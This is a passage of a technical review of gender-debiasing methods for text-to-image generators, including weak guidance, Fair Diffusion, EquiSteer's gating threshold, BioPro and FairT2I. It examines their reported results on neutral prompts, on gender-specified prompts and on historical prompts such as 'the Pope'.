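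Lee and Kim point out that adjusting the share of images filtered to the original gender mix brings the result closer to even. About 81% of the original doctors were men, and when Lee and Kim applied the filter to half the images, 53% of the men became women. That left roughly 38% men, so most of the doctors were now women. If every change succeeds, filtering a share of 1 − 0.5/M of the images produces an even split, where M is the original share of men. For doctors, that means filtering 38% of the images.

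The same calculation gives 50% for a prompt that produces only men, whether it is "a mechanic" or "the Pope", so a person has to recognize that "the Pope" should be left alone. The main experiments include no prompts where history determines the gender, and they use prompts such as "a female sheriff" only to score images that the filter has already changed.

Word-level control could still help when a prompt fixes one person's gender and leaves another's open. Lee and Kim applied opposite changes to the two people in "a doctor and a nurse", turning the male doctor into a woman and the female nurse into a man while keeping the layout of the picture. In "the Pope and a journalist", a user could apply the filter to "journalist" alone, although the image network might still apply the change to the Pope as well.

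## Methods that check the prompt before they intervene, 2025 and 2026

With DebFilter, a person has to decide not to correct the prompt "the Pope". A service with many users would have to automate that decision. EquiSteer (Gaintseva and colleagues, July 2026) measures how strongly the image network already expresses a gender for a prompt, and switches the correction off above a threshold. Their evaluation, which they took from an earlier method with no such check, covers both neutral prompts and prompts that state a gender.

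### Scoring both kinds of prompt

The earlier method is called weak guidance. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, wanted a correction that balances professions without disturbing other requests, such as "A photo of a car". (This is a different paper from the StayFair study, whose authors shorten to the same name.)

Kim and colleagues started from the random noise. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 1,000 images of a CEO, only about 30 show women, which suggests that few starting noises lead to a woman. They then generated images from "A photo of a female CEO", turned these back into noise, and generated again from that noise with the neutral prompt. More of the new images than usual showed women. They conclude that the noises leading to women lie close together, so a small push can reach them. However, the noising formula never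 quite removes the original image, and the faint trace that remains may instead explain the increase.

The push is a vector, φ("female") − φ(""), where φ is the text encoder and "" is an empty prompt. For each image, the software picks "female" or "male" at random and adds the matching vector to the prompt's embedding, but only from the end-of-sequence token onward. This token marks the end of the prompt, and padding fills the positions after it. In "a male nurse", the numbers for "male" and "nurse" don't change, so the image network still receives the stated gender. Weak guidance therefore acts on every prompt without checking it, and preserves stated attributes because of where it adds the vector.

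In the supplement to the conference version, *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the researchers scored prompts that state a gender for the same eight professions they used to measure balance. They generated 300 images for each "female" prompt and each "male" prompt and labelled them with CLIP. The table gives averages over the eight professions for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

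| Method | Distance from an even split, neutral prompts | Correct gender, "female" prompts | Correct gender, "male" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.404 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.168 | 90.9% | 47.1% |
| Weak guidance | 0.163 | 99.1% | 96.5% |

Fair Diffusion and weak guidance perform equally well on neutral prompts. Forty people counted the men and women in the images, and their counts also gave the two methods nearly equal scores, 0.153 and 0.155. The methods differ only on prompts that state a gender.

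Fair Diffusion's design implies a success rate near 50%, because if every random push works, half the images of "a male pilot" show women. But some results in Gaintseva and colleagues' comparison are odd. The method made 73.9% of pilots women and only 16.2% of nurses men. Half the pushes go toward "male person", so even if every push toward "female person" worked, about 48% of the pushes toward "male person" must have produced a pilot whom CLIP labelled a woman. For "a male pilot", only 29% of the images counted as men, although the prompt specified a man and half the pushes were toward one. Kim and colleagues report that people in Fair Diffusion's images often have both male and female features, which may have caused CLIP to misclassify some of them.

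These figures probably come from a single experiment. For Fair Diffusion on prompts that state a gender, Gaintseva and colleagues report exactly the same results as Kim and colleagues, including the standard deviations. The figures for neutral prompts also match the averages that Kim and colleagues report for the original model and for weak guidance. Nobody seems to have independently confirmed the poor result for Fair Diffusion, though the result for prompts that state a gender is hardly surprising.

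Weak guidance avoids damage partly because it changes images less. On Stable Diffusion 2, it kept the stated gender in at least 98% of images for every profession, but the distance from an even split on neutral prompts fell only from 0.44 to 0.36. Fair Diffusion reached 0.17 on the same model. Weak guidance also depends heavily on wording. Kim and colleagues tried 35 professions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five other phrasings, such as "a painting of a mechanic" and "a mechanic working". When the gender shares were averaged over the phrasings, the distance from an even split was 0.32 with and without the method, compared with 0.13 for Fair Diffusion. A method can keep stated genders because it has little effect on any prompt, so that score is only meaningful alongside the score on neutral prompts.

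### How EquiSteer's gate works

EquiSteer acts on the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image. Preparation takes two steps:

1. Run the image network on 126 pairs of prompts that differ in gender, such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". Comparing the layers' outputs gives a steering vector for "male" and one for "female", at every layer and denoising step.
2. Set the gate's threshold for each gender. For this, Gaintseva and colleagues used two professions outside the test set, cleaner and counselor, with ten starting noises per prompt.

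The quantity the gate uses is a dot product. At the first denoising step, the software takes one chosen layer, computes the dot product of the steering vector with the output at each position in the image, and keeps the largest value. It keeps the largest because the signs of gender may occupy only part of the picture. The threshold is halfway between the average of this value on prompts that state the gender and its average on neutral prompts:

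threshold = (m_specific + m_neutral) / 2

Suppose the average is 6 for "a male cleaner" and similar prompts, and 2 for "a cleaner" and similar prompts. The threshold is then 4. A prompt that scores above 4 for "male", or above the corresponding threshold for "female", goes through with no intervention. For any other prompt, the software picks a gender at random with equal odds and changes the output h of every cross-attention layer at every step:

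1. Remove whatever h already contains along the gender directions: h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the steering vectors.
2. Add the chosen gender: h″ = h′ + αs, where s is its steering vector.
3. Rescale h″ to the original length of h.

The removal step uses the same orthogonal projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word embeddings in 2016, but applies it inside the image network. The strength α is the average dot product on prompts that state the gender, so the added signal is about as strong as if the user had typed "male" or "female".

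With both parts in place, the distance from an even split on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.404 to 0.051 for the eight professions. When the prompt stated a gender, the images matched it 99.1% of the time for "female" and 99.4% for "male". On two newer models, SDXL and SANA, the distance fell from 0.381 to 0.075 and from 0.473 to 0.097, respectively.

### The same method without the gate

Gaintseva and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their score is the absolute difference between a gender's share of images and one half. The best score is 0 for neutral prompts and 0.5 for prompts that state a gender, since every image should then show that gender.

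| Version | Neutral prompts (best 0) | "Female" prompts (best 0.5) | "Male" prompts (best 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 0.165 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
| Removing and adding | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| Removing and adding, with the gate | 0.051 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

A score of 0.230 would correspond to 73% men if every profession still leaned male. The study's text calls the score "recall", but the score ignores direction, so it doesn't measure the share of correct images. A prompt for "a male teacher" that gave 27% men would also score 0.230. The average share of correct images could therefore be at most 73%.

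Removal improves the balance on neutral prompts but does the most harm to prompts that state a gender. It deletes the requested gender along with the stereotype, and the random draw then replaces it with the other gender half the time. The calibration matrix had the same conflict. The gate avoids it by exempting prompts that state a gender, and the scores of 0.492 and 0.495 show that this works well.

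The improvement in the neutral score is harder to explain, because a gate can only withhold the correction from a neutral prompt, which normally leaves its images more skewed. Part of the drop from 0.095 to 0.051 may come from the number of images. Without the gate, the scores for single professions are all multiples of 0.01, which suggests 100 images each. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.04 with 100 images, and about 0.01 with the 1,000 that Gaintseva and colleagues used in the main test.

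### How often the gate is wrong

A second experiment in EquiSteer's supplement gives a less favourable picture. Gaintseva and colleagues multiplied every threshold by a constant. At 0, the gate exempts every prompt, which gives the original model. At large values it exempts none. The default is 1:

| Threshold multiplied by | SD 1.5, neutral prompts | SD 1.5, "female" prompts | SANA, neutral prompts | SANA, "female" prompts |
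|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 | 98.8% | 0.463 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.253 | 98.8% | 0.153 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.128 | 93.2% | 0.070 | 89.5% |
| 2 | 0.113 | 88.0% | 0.065 | 59.0% |

The columns for neutral prompts show the distance from an even split, and the other columns show the share of images with the correct gender. At a multiplier of 2, SANA drew a man for only 55.5% of "male" prompts, close to the 50% expected by chance. EquiSteer can evidently override a stated gender almost completely once a prompt passes the gate.

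The default setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives a distance of 0.253 here, compared with 0.051 in the main results. Gaintseva and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 0.253 is right, EquiSteer is less effective on neutral prompts than weak guidance or Fair Diffusion. The gate may be the reason. If the distance is 0.430 for images the gate exempts and 0.113 for the rest, a distance of 0.253 means the gate exempted roughly 44% of the neutral images.

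That is far more than the error rates in the same supplement, where the gate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wrongly exempts 5% of neutral prompts and misses 3% of prompts that state a gender. The supplement also reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt stating a gender has a higher dot product than a random neutral one. The AUROC is 0.899 for the weaker of the two directions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at least 0.988 for SDXL and SANA. Error rates of 5% and 3% would imply an AUROC of at least 0.92, so the error rates and the AUROC probably come from different images.

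In another check, two people labelled 50 images from SANA and 50 from SANA with EquiSteer, spread over the eight professions. The share of women was 36% for the original model and 24% with EquiSteer. The 36% makes the original model look more balanced than it is, because female nurses and male pilots cancel out when all professions are combined. But 24% is still much further from half than the main results suggest, even allowing for the small sample. For race, the same annotators found a clear improvement on both SDXL and SANA, with the White share falling from about two thirds to about 15%, against a target of 20% for each of five groups.

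Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can be too cautious or too permissive. They also find that longer prompts raise the dot product, so the gate exempts more of them. A detailed request for a doctor "working late at night" may get no correction merely because it is long. For long prompts, they suggest raising the threshold with a multiplier of 1.5 for SANA and 2 for SDXL. With a multiplier of 2, SDXL still showed the stated gender in at least 98% of images, but the share showing the requested race fell from 86% at the default to 62%.

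The gate turns the correction on or off for the whole picture, so if a prompt asks for "a male CEO and a nurse", the word "male" can switch off the correction for the nurse as well. Gaintseva and colleagues propose gating the correction separately for each person as future work.

### Difference awareness and BioPro

EquiSteer's gate is based on the assumption that some prompts should be treated differently from others. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue for this more generally in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which is about language models. They write that fairness research has mostly favoured treating all groups the same, but that a correct or fair answer sometimes depends on the group. Their example is the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They call the ability to recognize such cases difference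 awareness.

Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which concern facts, from normative tests, which concern values, and from tests of correlation alone. For image generators, who can appear as "the Pope" is a descriptive question, while what share of generated doctors should be women is a normative one. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. They found that difference awareness is separate from other kinds of fairness and that existing debiasing methods could reduce it.

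Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, extend the idea to image captioning and image generation. They want a corrected image model to make men and women equally likely when the prompt is neutral, keep any stated gender, and change the embedding little. They count any prompt without an explicit gender as neutral, as *LightFair* does, so these conditions don't preserve a gender that the subject only implies, as in "the Pope".

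BioPro does have a rule for when to intervene, but it applies only to captions. A captioning model should write "a man" when the picture clearly shows one and "a person" when the gender is unclear. The software finds the main directions along which the model's internal representation differs between matched pictures of men and women. It then measures how far a new picture's representation extends along the first direction, and removes the gender component only if this value is below a threshold δ. Lin and colleagues choose the δ that maximizes

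∫₀^δ p_n(x) dx + λ ∫_δ^∞ p_e(x) dx

Here p_n is the distribution of the value for pictures with unclear gender, p_e is the distribution for pictures with clear gender, and λ sets how much it matters to leave the clear ones alone. The best threshold is where p_n(δ) = λ · p_e(δ). This resembles EquiSteer's midpoint, except that it uses the whole shape of both distributions and lets the designer decide which mistake is worse. (By this formula, a larger λ should protect more of the clear pictures. In the tests it protected fewer, so the software may weight the terms the other way round.)

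For the captioning model LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with gendered words changed as follows:

| Version | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| Projection on every picture | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| Projection below the threshold only | 23.0% | 68.7% |

The threshold recovered about a third of the gendered words that the uniform projection had removed from the clear pictures, and kept most of the improvement on the unclear ones. It is useful but imperfect, since clear pictures still lost almost 12 percentage points.

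For image generation, Lin and colleagues do not check the prompt first. They project every prompt's embedding and add a term that moves embeddings of female prompts toward those of male ones, or the reverse. The two directions give two matrices, one for prompts whose images mostly show women and one for prompts whose images mostly show men. Images of "the Pope" mostly show men, so a system that chose between the matrices this way would push those images toward showing women.

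They tested ten occupations on FLUX.1-dev with 100 images per prompt. The average share of the more common gender fell from 93.2% to 67.8%. When the prompt stated a gender, 0.2% of images showed the wrong one. They dropped the gate because it seemed unnecessary, since none of the methods they compared got many stated genders wrong.

Some of those methods did little damage because they had little effect. The hard projection made no errors on stated genders, but it lowered the share of the more common gender only to 92.3%. Hirota and colleagues had found that it often overrode a stated gender on an older model. FairImagen is a better argument for leaving the gate out, because it lowered the share to 72.5% and still made no errors on stated genders, which its developers had not reported testing. FLUX seems to follow an explicit "male" or "female" much more reliably than older models do.

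This makes a gate less necessary on new models when the prompt states a gender. Historical prompts may not be equally safe, because they contain no gender word for the model to follow. All ten test subjects were occupations.

### A strong stereotype and a historical fact

EquiSteer's gate might unintentionally exempt "the Pope" from debiasing. If the image network associates the word strongly enough with men, the dot product could exceed the threshold, and the software would treat the prompt as it treats "a male doctor". But the dot product measures how strongly the network expresses "male", which a stereotype can increase as much as a fact can.

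The following scores are invented, with the threshold at 4 as before:

| Prompt | Score for "male" | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 2.5 | corrects | right |
| "a male doctor" | 6 | exempts | right |
| "the Pope" | 5 | exempts | right |
| "a carpenter" | 4.5 | exempts | wrong, the stereotype stays |
| "the doge of Venice" | 3 | corrects | wrong, half the doges become women |

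No single threshold can fix both mistakes, because correcting the carpenter takes a threshold above 4.5 and exempting the doge takes one below 3. The same conflict occurs whenever a stereotype scores higher than a fact. The rule Lin and colleagues use for captions has this limitation too, but the problem rarely arises there because a caption only has to reflect what is visible in the picture.

It is unknown whether real prompts overlap like this. Neither the EquiSteer paper nor its supplement includes a historical prompt. The closest experiment tested the gate on religion, disability and wealth, with prompts such as "a muslim man" and "a man in a wheelchair". The gate separated all of them perfectly from "a man", using 20 images of each. But these prompts all name the attribute or a visible sign of it. "The Pope" implies maleness only through its subject, so the signal could be weaker or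 lie in a different layer.

Finding the answer would take little compute, because the gate needs only the first denoising step, not complete images. One could compute the score for a hundred historical offices that only men held, both famous and obscure, and for a hundred present-day occupations, then see how far the two sets of scores overlap.

The overlap matters more for EquiSteer than for a weaker correction, because EquiSteer removes the gender signal and then adds one as strong as an explicit request. If the gate lets a historical prompt through, there is little reason to expect the subject's own association with men to survive. FairImagen had no gate but still left the Pope mostly male, possibly because its correction was too weak to change him.

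### Asking a language model instead

Checking a prompt with a language model can draw on knowledge about the subject that a dot product doesn't capture. In *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance*, Sakurai, Koyama and Sato (2025) use a language model to find possible biases in a prompt, then steer the image toward a chosen distribution. Their system, FairT2I, splits the guidance signal into a component for each group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", and reweights the components to match the target shares. A language model could in principle set the share of men at 100% for "the Pope" and 50% for "a carpenter", however strongly the image network associates each with men. Unlike Fair Diffusion's lookup table, it could also read the rest of the prompt and recognize that "a firefighter in Victorian London" is not a neutral request.

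A language model that checks prompts for bias may detect that a prompt could produce skewed images without judging whether the skew is correct, so it may well flag "the Pope". Wan and colleagues found that a language model can answer a factual question correctly and then plan a picture that contradicts its answer. Lin and colleagues, summarizing the work on difference awareness, note that instructing language models to correct their own biases tends to make them worse at recognizing legitimate differences. A language model may also be wrong about obscure events, which it has the least information about, and it delays every request. Unlike a dot product of 4.5, though, its output includes a reason in words, so someone can read why it exempted a prompt and correct the mistake.
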